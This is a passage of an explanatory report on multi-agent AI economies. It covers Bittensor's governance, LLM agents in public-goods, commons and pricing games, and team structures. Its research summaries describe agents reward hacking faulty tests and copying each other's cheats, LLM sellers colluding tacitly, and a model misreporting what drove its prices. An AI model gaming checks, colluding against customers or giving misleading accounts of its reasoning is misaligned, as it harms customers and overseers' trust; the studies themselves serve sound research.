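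A more serious problem is that the study's measure of performance is itself a measure of agreement. For miners, Lui and Sun used what Bittensor calls trust, the share of a miner's total that remains after the algorithm cuts the high scores. In the earlier example, this is 0.26/0.41, or 63%. A miner that every validator scored at 0.01 would have a trust of 100% and earn almost nothing, as it should if its work is poor. A low correlation between trust and reward therefore doesn't show that good miners go unpaid. The study gives strong evidence that a few wallets controlled most subnets, but tells us little about whether they used that control to reward good work.

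The same problem affects one of Lui and Sun's proposed reforms, which would pay miners partly according to their trust. If trust alone decided the payments, a miner that everyone agreed was bad would earn as much as one that everyone agreed was excellent.

Another proposal would cap the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In the typical subnet, this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1% and 2% to about 20%. But the calculation assumes that nobody moves their stake in response. A large holder could avoid the cap by splitting their stake across many wallets, a form of Sybil attack.

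### Letting investors choose the subnets

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025 because Bittensor changed its economics the next day. Until then, the 64 largest validators voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automated pool. Subnets that attract more investment receive more new TAO. Yuma Consensus still divides the rewards within each subnet.

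In principle, this should help good subnets, because investors lose money if they back bad ones. But a token's price also depends on how the pool works. Maymin, who co-owns a project on the network, shows that staking a small amount of new TAO in a pool raises the price by about twice that amount divided by the TAO already there. Adding 10 TAO raises the price by about 2% in a pool of 1,000 TAO, but by 0.02% in a pool of 100,000.

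Maymin found that, as expected, tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third, by an average of 1.01 percentage points a day from February 2025 to March 2026. The gap fell from 1.17 points to 0.51 after the network halved the amount of TAO it issued in December 2025. Traders could not easily profit from the gap, because trading costs exceeded the gains on a portfolio of $100,000. These results suggest that a rising token price can reflect the flow of new TAO as well as investors' opinion of the subnet's work.

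Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) acknowledges that, under the rule at the time, "a subnet nobody uses still collects a slice of every block". In July 2026 the network introduced a threshold near the price of the 32nd-ranked subnet, below which rewards fall sharply. Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* analyses a snapshot in which the subnets below the threshold had about 38% of the demand but received only about 10% of the new TAO. "Demand" here is calculated from token prices, so the threshold cuts rewards for subnets that investors dislike, whether or not customers use them.

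New TAO also goes to people who haven't chosen a subnet. They stake their TAO on the "root" network and receive a share of the rewards from every subnet. In 2026 they were receiving about 983 TAO a day, or 26% of everything the network issued, according to Bittensor's *v441 upgrade*.

More recent evidence on who controls the voting within subnets is more limited. FlowSniper Research, an anonymous group of analysts, reported in 2026 that four validators had "won" 91% of the subnets and that one of them had won 52%. This suggests that control is still concentrated, but the figures aren't directly comparable with Lui and Sun's shares of stake.

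### What the network sells

Some subnets provide working AI services. Chutes, one of the best known, runs models for customers. The TAO Daily, a community news site, reported that Chutes added the language model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Another developer trained that model, and Chutes supplies the computing power to run it. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* reports that many subnets are attracting users and earning revenue, but its author disclosed a financial interest in the network's success. The report also notes that only about 20% of the TAO in circulation is staked in subnets, so which ones receive support depends on a minority of the money.

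Paying customers provide a check on quality that validators' agreement doesn't. One subnet, BlockMachine, pays miners only for the services that customers use, according to The TAO Daily's *Bittensor's New Inference Layer Landed this Week*. The network destroys the unspent rewards, so the amount destroyed shows how much capacity went unused. This check works best when buyers can tell whether they got what they paid for.

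The network's most prominent research product was Covenant-72B, a language model that more than 70 independent contributors trained on ordinary hardware. Unchained's *covenant ai calls bittensor decentralization theatre exits network as tao falls 15* calls its training the largest decentralised run of its kind. Covenant-72B shows that token rewards can pay for a substantial joint project, but its developer, Covenant AI, left the network in April 2026 after a dispute about who was really in charge.

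### Who controls the rules

Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending the company's rewards, removing its power to moderate its own community channels and selling tokens to pressure it. Dare called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", and the price of TAO fell 15% within two hours, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

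Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend rewards. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this had affected their rewards just as anyone else's sale would. At the time, a subnet's rewards depended on how much TAO investors were putting in or taking out, so even on Steeves's account, a large investor could reduce a team's income by selling tokens in its subnets. Steeves didn't respond to the broader claim that he controlled the network's governance.

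The official documentation supports part of Dare's criticism. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, upgrades to the network go through three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, and token holders have no on-chain vote. The developers removed an earlier system in which large validators could vote. Whoever controls the keys can change the network's rules, including the share of stake that sets the benchmark in Yuma Consensus. The documentation doesn't show that Steeves personally controls the keys.

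A planned replacement would let up to 32 representatives of the leading subnet owners and root validators block a proposal, but a proposal would pass automatically if they did nothing. It was not yet in operation in August 2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance Plan*. It would spread control more widely than three keys do, but still among those with the largest stakes and the most valuable subnets.

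The rules for paying owners also let Covenant keep receiving the owner's 18% after it left, according to The TAO Daily's *bittensor community presses const on the conviction upgrade*. Bittensor has since let people take over a subnet by locking up enough of its tokens for long enough. At first this was cheap for some subnets, so in August 2026 the developers raised the requirement to more than 18% of the eligible tokens. This cut the number of subnets that someone could take over for less than 1,000 TAO from 23 to 5, according to Bittensor's *conviction normalization*. Whoever takes over a subnet gains the owner's income and the power to change how the subnet divides its rewards, without having to show that they can run the service better.

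## When do collectives of agents turn to free-riding, collusion or cheating?

A Bittensor validator that copies other validators' scores benefits from tests it didn't pay for. Economists call this free-riding, and it can ruin a collective even if every member would prefer that everyone did their share. Other collectives fail because their members cooperate in harmful ways, as when sellers collude against their customers or agents on a team learn from one another how to cheat.

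### Free-riding on a common fund

Game theorists study free-riding with the public goods game. Each of N players starts a round with e tokens and pays x of them into a common fund. The operator multiplies the fund by α and divides it equally among the players, whatever they contributed. A player therefore ends the round with

e − x + α × (total contributions)/N,

where α is larger than 1 but smaller than N. Suppose seven players have 20 tokens each and α is 1.6. A contributed token grows to 1.6, but the contributor gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32. If one player keeps its 20 while the other six contribute, it ends with 47.4 and they end with 27.4. Each player does better by contributing nothing, and if they all do that, they stay at 20.

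In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents, all running the same language model, played this game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Agents in the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or fine each other. Each token spent gave another agent a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. With the extra tokens, each agent would earn 52 per round if all cooperated fully and 40 if all free-rode.

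| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less (%) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
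| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning often leads models to free-ride. The table supports this only in part, because among the three versions of o3-mini, those that reasoned for longer contributed more. However, the high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each.

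The game also gave agents little selfish reason to contribute. It changed their names every round, so no agent could build a reputation or repay a particular partner later. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models aren't inherently less cooperative but respond more closely to incentives. On this view, o1-mini kept its tokens because it understood the game. The instructions set no goal, so it is unclear whether the other models were generous or hadn't noticed that contributing cost them money.

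Fines are a well-tested remedy for free-riding among people. In the human experiment, players imposed 1.66 fines for every reward, while every model used rewards more often than fines. Fines can do more harm than good, because each one destroys three of the target's tokens and one belonging to the agent that imposes it. The high-effort o3-mini agents contributed a fair amount but earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

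*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to fine others raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens in a similar game, but produced no gain among LLM agents at any model size. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that agents will react as people do. First-round contributions were close to human levels in eight of eleven open models, but no model's final contributions were. Reversing the order in which two actions were listed changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

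### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Newer language models free-ride more consistently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told each agent to maximise its own points. When the games were played only once, all the recent models nearly always chose the selfish option, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, from 2024, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

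They then tried several changes to the rules. With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, agents met new partners and saw a record of those partners' recent behaviour. With mediation, agents could delegate their decisions to a mediator that followed a plan everyone knew in advance. With contracts, agents agreed to pay each other depending on what they did. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

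A contract can remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must pay 2 to the other player, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

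The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. The last column shows the results after a simulated population of users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Rules | Even mix of models (%) | After users switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32 | – |
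| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

Contracts are the closest of these to paying for help, and they worked best in an even mix of models. The last column suggests that competition between models need not destroy cooperation if the rules reward it. However, contracts and mediators both need outside enforcement, which the experiment provided without charging the agents for it.

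Reputation had a surprisingly weak effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of another round was 80%, well above c/b, which is 1/2, so cooperation could have been an equilibrium. But the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner, the opposite of what the theory predicts. ALIGN's agents did much better, but they could read written judgements, and their instructions explained why their reputation might matter.

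Some models fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models on tasks for which agents needed information from each other. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17%. GPT-5-mini seemed to understand when to submit its work but often withheld information from others. The correlation between capability and cooperation was only 0.16, though a test of eight models could have detected only a very strong relationship. Paying agents to cover the cost of sharing may not be enough if some of them withhold information they could share for free.

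### Draining a shared resource

Agents can also free-ride by taking too much from a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five LLM agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that they can pollute. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the general rules. The pool holds up to 100 units, and each agent privately decides how much to take. What remains then doubles, up to 100 units. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units; otherwise the game lasts 12 rounds.

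Five agents can take 10 units each from a full pool of 100 units in every round. If one of them takes 20, only 40 units remain, and the pool grows back to 80. To refill it, the group must take 30 units in the next round instead of 50. If the agents share that 20-unit loss equally, the greedy agent gains 10 units and loses 4. But if all five take 20, the pool is empty after one round.

In the 2024 experiments, all but the most powerful models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best model kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. To help, Piatti and colleagues told agents what would happen to the resource if everyone took more than a sustainable amount. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the idea was that agents might be overfishing because they couldn't predict the long-term consequences. *Theory of Scene* leaves this hint out of its tests,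 on the grounds that it gives agents the reasoning they should do themselves.

More recent agents can manage a shared pool under favourable conditions. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a similar pool close to full. When some agents had more power than others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often.

Human communities have often avoided such collapses. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that their members did so by monitoring one another, applying graduated sanctions and governing the resource at several levels, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts. All of these methods require people to know what each person took from the resource.

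### Sellers that keep prices high

The forces that sustain useful cooperation can also sustain collusion. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a day at a high price. A seller that undercuts its rival slightly takes nearly all the customers and earns about 10 that day. But if the rival responds with a permanent price war, neither earns anything afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price high is worth 5/(1 − γ), so undercutting doesn't pay if γ is at least 1/2. If four sellers shared the same total profit, each would earn only 2.5 a day, and γ would have to be at least 3/4 to deter undercutting.

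The sellers can collude without making an agreement or exchanging messages, as long as each can see the others' prices and expects them to retaliate against a price cut. For them, this is stable cooperation, but their customers pay higher prices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated earnings from each price, given the most recent prices in the market. The program updates the table after each result and sometimes tries another price at random. The programs began with no knowledge of the market, couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude.

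The pricing programs usually settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, and then both gradually returned to the earlier prices. This shows that the programs had learned to deter undercutting, and hadn't simply failed to find the most profitable price. Collusion weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four. The main practical limitation was that learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

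Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told LLM agents to maximise their firms' long-term profits and let them see all past prices. The instructions didn't suggest cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars, but the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. An August 2026 update reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

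Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. When one passage repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the passage mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. To test why, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a warning about price wars taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices up.

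Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much. They studied a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, and where most standard learning programs eventually price close to cost. LLM agents that chose a new price every round, after reading a full history that included their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, and updated a range of likely prices every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced agents of the same kind. The two setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

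Mixed markets were less predictable. Sometimes one LLM agent kept its price high while another repeatedly undercut it to win customers, though both prices stayed above cost. LLM agents also earned more than many standard pricing programs, at least while those programs were still learning. This gives firms a commercial reason to adopt LLM agents.

Regulators can't rely on what the agents write. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the stated reasoning of nine language models with their pricing. The most collusive model openly reported its cooperative intentions but gave a misleading account of what its prices depended on. The model that described its pricing most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level.

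*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one selling agent is less patient than another, so differences between sellers can help customers. In its example with two sellers, an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would undercut its rival even if it expected a price war. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy called a governance graph. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes it as one program that watches the market for signs of collusion and another that imposes increasingly severe penalties, which would give a distributed market a central authority.

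### Price wars and fraud

Markets can also fail because sellers compete too hard. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in a scenario called The Crash, in which five LLM-run firms sold the same product for up to 365 days. Each firm paid 1 per unit plus overheads of 2 a day. Customers compared a few firms chosen at random and bought from the cheapest. With about 30 customers a day, all five firms could cover their costs only if the average price was at least 1.33.

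When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. The survivors then raised their prices to more than three times the unit cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices averaged 1.94. Each figure comes from only 15 firms across three runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Claude and the other two models is large.

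Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the firms to keep their prices above cost even if competitors went lower. When customers compared three firms, the bankruptcy rate fell to 7% if all five Gemini firms had this instruction, but stayed above 80% if only three did. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all of them had the instruction. Letting customers compare more firms, which normally helps customers, made these markets less stable.

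The second scenario, The Lemon Market, had twelve buyers and twelve sellers of used cars. One dishonest party controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever the reputation of one of its sellers fell below 0.3, the party replaced that seller with a new identity whose reputation started at 0.8.

The buyers avoided most of the fraud. False sellers took less than 5% of the revenue when there were three of them and 10% to 17% when there were nine. However, the number of offers fell from about ten per round to six as buyers became more cautious, so honest sellers probably lost business too. When half the sellers were false, instructions to compare each car's price, description and seller's reputation reduced the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

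To compare models, Karten and colleagues combined four measures into an Economic Alignment Score from 0 to 1. The measures cover stability, resistance to fraud, welfare and profit. A model's size was a poor guide to its score:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after special training | 0.79 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before special training | 0.47 |
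| GPT-5.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.18 |

Karten and colleagues conclude that healthy market behaviour is separate from general capability and that developers can train for it directly. In The Crash, the trained firms also helped their competitors, whose survival rate rose from 0% to 68%. The results show that a larger model isn't necessarily a better market participant. But the training rewarded much of what the score measures, and the trained model's opponents never adapted to it.

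The score is also seriously flawed because it measures welfare as the share of firms that survive and does not directly reward low prices. A cartel whose members all survived by charging steady, high prices would do well on stability, welfare and profit. The instruction that prevented price wars could also help sellers collude, because it told them not to follow a competitor's price cuts. A market designer therefore has to consider customers separately, since keeping sellers in business can harm customers.

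Simulated markets with newer models have other problems. *BazaarBench* (2026) ran resale markets with 100 agents for 30 simulated days under ordinary instructions. Some agents offered things they didn't own, took on too many commitments or disclosed personal information. Overcommitment reached the last of the study's five stages 141 times with GPT-5.5, 144 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 65 with GPT-5.4-mini. These counts don't show which model was most careful, because agents in a more active market have more opportunities to fail.

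### Cheating that spreads

Agents can undermine a collective even when they have nothing to gain at each other's expense. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code specially for the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the problem or cheat.

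Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. The main cause was a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

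Cheating then spread quickly. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After seeing just one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% of those that had seen none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat most may depend on the task.

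Vaid suggests two explanations, and the evidence supports both. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they may learn a working method from the cheat itself. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. But many agents copied cheats that had no approval. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

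To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This gap alone doesn't prove that cheating spread from agent to agent, because only the original cheater's neighbours were assigned a cheating neighbour at random. But the experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw make it very likely that cheating did spread this way.

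The spread wasn't inevitable, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

Early warnings from honest agents were the most effective remedy. When a cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents copied it if they received no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. But when a cheat had been marked as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

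Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. The agents were not paid. A network that pays for accepted work would add a financial reason to copy a cheat, while fines or lost business might discourage copying. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

### Conditions for useful cooperation

These studies suggest that cooperation is more likely to last and serve its purpose when rewards depend on the real goal rather than an easy substitute, because agents quickly learn the difference. For programming, Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. That works only if somebody can check the result. Otherwise, a network has to rely on agents' reports about each other.

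Agents also need to see enough of one another's conduct to avoid or penalise those that don't do their share. But sellers can use each other's prices to sustain collusion, and agents can learn how to cheat from a public record of rejected cheating attempts. A designer might therefore publish whether an agent kept its promises but withhold its planned prices, or remove rejected work from the shared record. Vaid proposes testing the second idea.

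Lasting relationships help agents cooperate but have a similar drawback. Tewolde and colleagues' agents achieved 59% of the possible gain when they kept the same partners and at most 32% when their partners changed. But sellers that expect to meet for years can punish undercutting more effectively, so customers may be better off if new sellers can easily enter the market. Limits on market power also make it harder for a few sellers to keep prices high, and the shared-pool experiments suggest that they may help prevent overuse. An open network needs some way to tell whether its many sellers have different owners, though.

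## Does a distributed network perform better than a centralised design?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty this week, and a merchant knows which surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. No planner can collect such facts before they go out of date, and people can't put some of what they know into words. Prices let others act on this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

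Hayek was joining a long dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners couldn't allocate resources efficiently, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no real market prices for them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them where there was a shortage and lowering them where there was a surplus. Hayek objected that this assumed the board would already have the knowledge it needed. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes decentralisation, on this view, as a necessity rather than just one way to organise an economy.

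But markets also take work to run. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* that the standard theory guarantees a balanced economy only if there is a market for every good under every possible future condition. A market might therefore replace a planner who can't know enough with a huge number of traders unable to keep track of all the prices. Shalizi calls the idea "seriously underbaked", but agent markets do add this kind of work. The coding market that Fradkin and Krishnan built used about a third more text than GPT-5.2 working alone, partly because several agents inspected each task before any started work.

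A fair comparison must also give both sides the same starting knowledge. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) warns against giving a simulated planner the true state of the economy while the market has to discover it, or the reverse.

### Can AI collect local knowledge?

AI would weaken Hayek's argument if it could gather and process information that human planners couldn't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make this case with a model of ownership. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first decide who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income by the Shapley value, so each party's share depends partly on what it could earn alone or with only some of the others.

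Local ownership encourages effort because managers who own their cafés can still earn something if they fall out with headquarters. Central ownership encourages it because effort may achieve more when one party directs both cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on effort, and α for the fraction of that return a manager could keep when working alone. The Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/6 to a manager's partnership with headquarters and 1/2 to working alone. Managers therefore have more reason to work under central ownership if

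λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to work when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, the condition requires coordination to raise the return on effort by more than 60%.

The result changes if headquarters can't obtain the managers' knowledge and a café is useless without that knowledge. Owning the second café then adds nothing to what headquarters can do with the first manager, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's case, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue AI undermines by turning local knowledge into data that can move. For example, a retailer's sales records can reveal what only a shopkeeper used to know.

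AI can also increase how much headquarters is able to process. With N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their cafés, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.5 if it can handle five, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. The first two figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that a manager's partnership with headquarters is worth nothing if headquarters can't handle that manager's café.

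The historical evidence fits the model but doesn't test it closely. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a head-office computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give out samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this growth happened before modern AI, and retail concentration has many causes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, including those that involve rare situations, need very fast reactions or legally require a human.

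Nobody in the model lies about what they know, so it leaves out a problem that matters a great deal to networks of separately owned agents. The wind companies' output records are already data, and the companies could send them to a central forecaster at almost no cost. They withhold them because sharing would help their competitors, which would still be true with better AI.

### What self-interest costs

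Economists measure the damage from selfish choices by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when everyone does what is best for themselves divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the classic example, from the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. The narrow road is never slower, so all the drivers choose it and everyone spends an hour on the road. If half of them took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the others would need only half an hour. The average would be 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1/(3/4) = 4/3.

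Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy for selfish routing is at most 4/3 on any road network where delays grow linearly with traffic. It can be much higher if congestion builds up suddenly. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, the price of anarchy would be about 3.5.

A payment can remove this loss. In the original example, a toll on the narrow road equal to the value of half an hour would make the two roads equally attractive when half the drivers used each. The toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others, much as a difference reward credits agents with what they add. But whoever sets the toll has to know how delays depend on traffic.

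Auctions between AI agents have a price of anarchy too. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues study agents that bid for users' requests and pay their bid if they win, in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026). Suppose a request is worth 10 to the best agent, which bids only 6 in the hope of a large profit. If the request is worth 7 to another agent, that agent can win by bidding 6.5, and the network loses 3 in value. If the request were worth at least 9 to several agents, competition would push the bids up towards 9, and a much worse agent could no longer win. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks towards zero as this competitive floor rises. They expect real markets to have such floors because developers often train cheap models to imitate the best ones.

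The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem explains the lost piano sales in the earlier example. It shows that no trading rules can make every worthwhile trade happen if the buyer and seller are free to walk away, get no outside money and have private, independent values drawn from overlapping ranges.

The piano example shows why. Erika and Peter can safely report their true values if their own reports affect only whether they trade, not the price each of them faces. To achieve this, the rules could charge Peter the value Erika reports and pay Erika the value Peter reports. If she values the piano at 0.5 and he values it at 0.8, he pays 0.5 and she receives 0.8, so somebody else has to supply the missing 0.3, which equals the entire gain from the trade. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average subsidy is 1/6 per pair, and no other mechanism that completes every worthwhile trade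 needs a smaller average subsidy.

The same theorem would apply to a central planner who asked Erika and Peter for their values and then ordered the sale, because they would have the same reasons to lie. The planner could subsidise the trade or force them to take part, but either would relax the theorem's conditions. Otherwise, centralisation helps only if the planner controls the agents' goals or can see their information directly. A company would gain both powers by buying all the wind farms, but neither by merely appointing itself coordinator of its rivals' farms.

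This problem is much smaller in larger markets. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1994 that in a simple auction with m buyers and m sellers, the share of the possible gain lost falls roughly in proportion to 1/m². A network may therefore lose little if it has many interchangeable agents, but could lose a lot if it depends on a few specialists.

### Teams with a common goal

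These results concern incentives, but the way agents communicate also affects how well they work. The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked in five ways:

- alone
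- as an independent team, whose three agents never communicated and whose answers were simply put together
- as a peer-to-peer team, whose three agents debated for three rounds and tried to reach a consensus
- as a centralised team, in which an orchestrator divided the work among three agents and checked it
- as a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between peers.

The table gives the single agents' average score and the relative change for three kinds of team. A change of +74.5%, for example, means the score rose from 34.9% to 60.9%.

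| Task | Single agent (% solved) | Independent team | Peer-to-peer team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9 | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7% | – | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

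Performance depended far more on the task than on whether teams were peer-to-peer or centralised. Across the five tasks with complete results, the average score was 48.9% for peer-to-peer teams, 47.2% for centralised teams and 47.7% for single agents. Hybrid teams had the smallest losses on planning (−39.1%) and software repair (−2.1%), but they needed about six times as many turns as a single agent.

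Records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial research, by contrast, agents could usefully study news, company filings and business operations at the same time.

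Kim and colleagues intended to give every design the same computing budget, but they don't appear to have done so. They allowed a single agent 10 steps and a peer-to-peer team 27. Judging by the reported successes per thousand tokens, peer-to-peer teams also used nearly three times as much text per task as a single agent. The extra computing may explain some of the teams' gains, and it makes their losses on planning look even worse.

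### Errors and predictions

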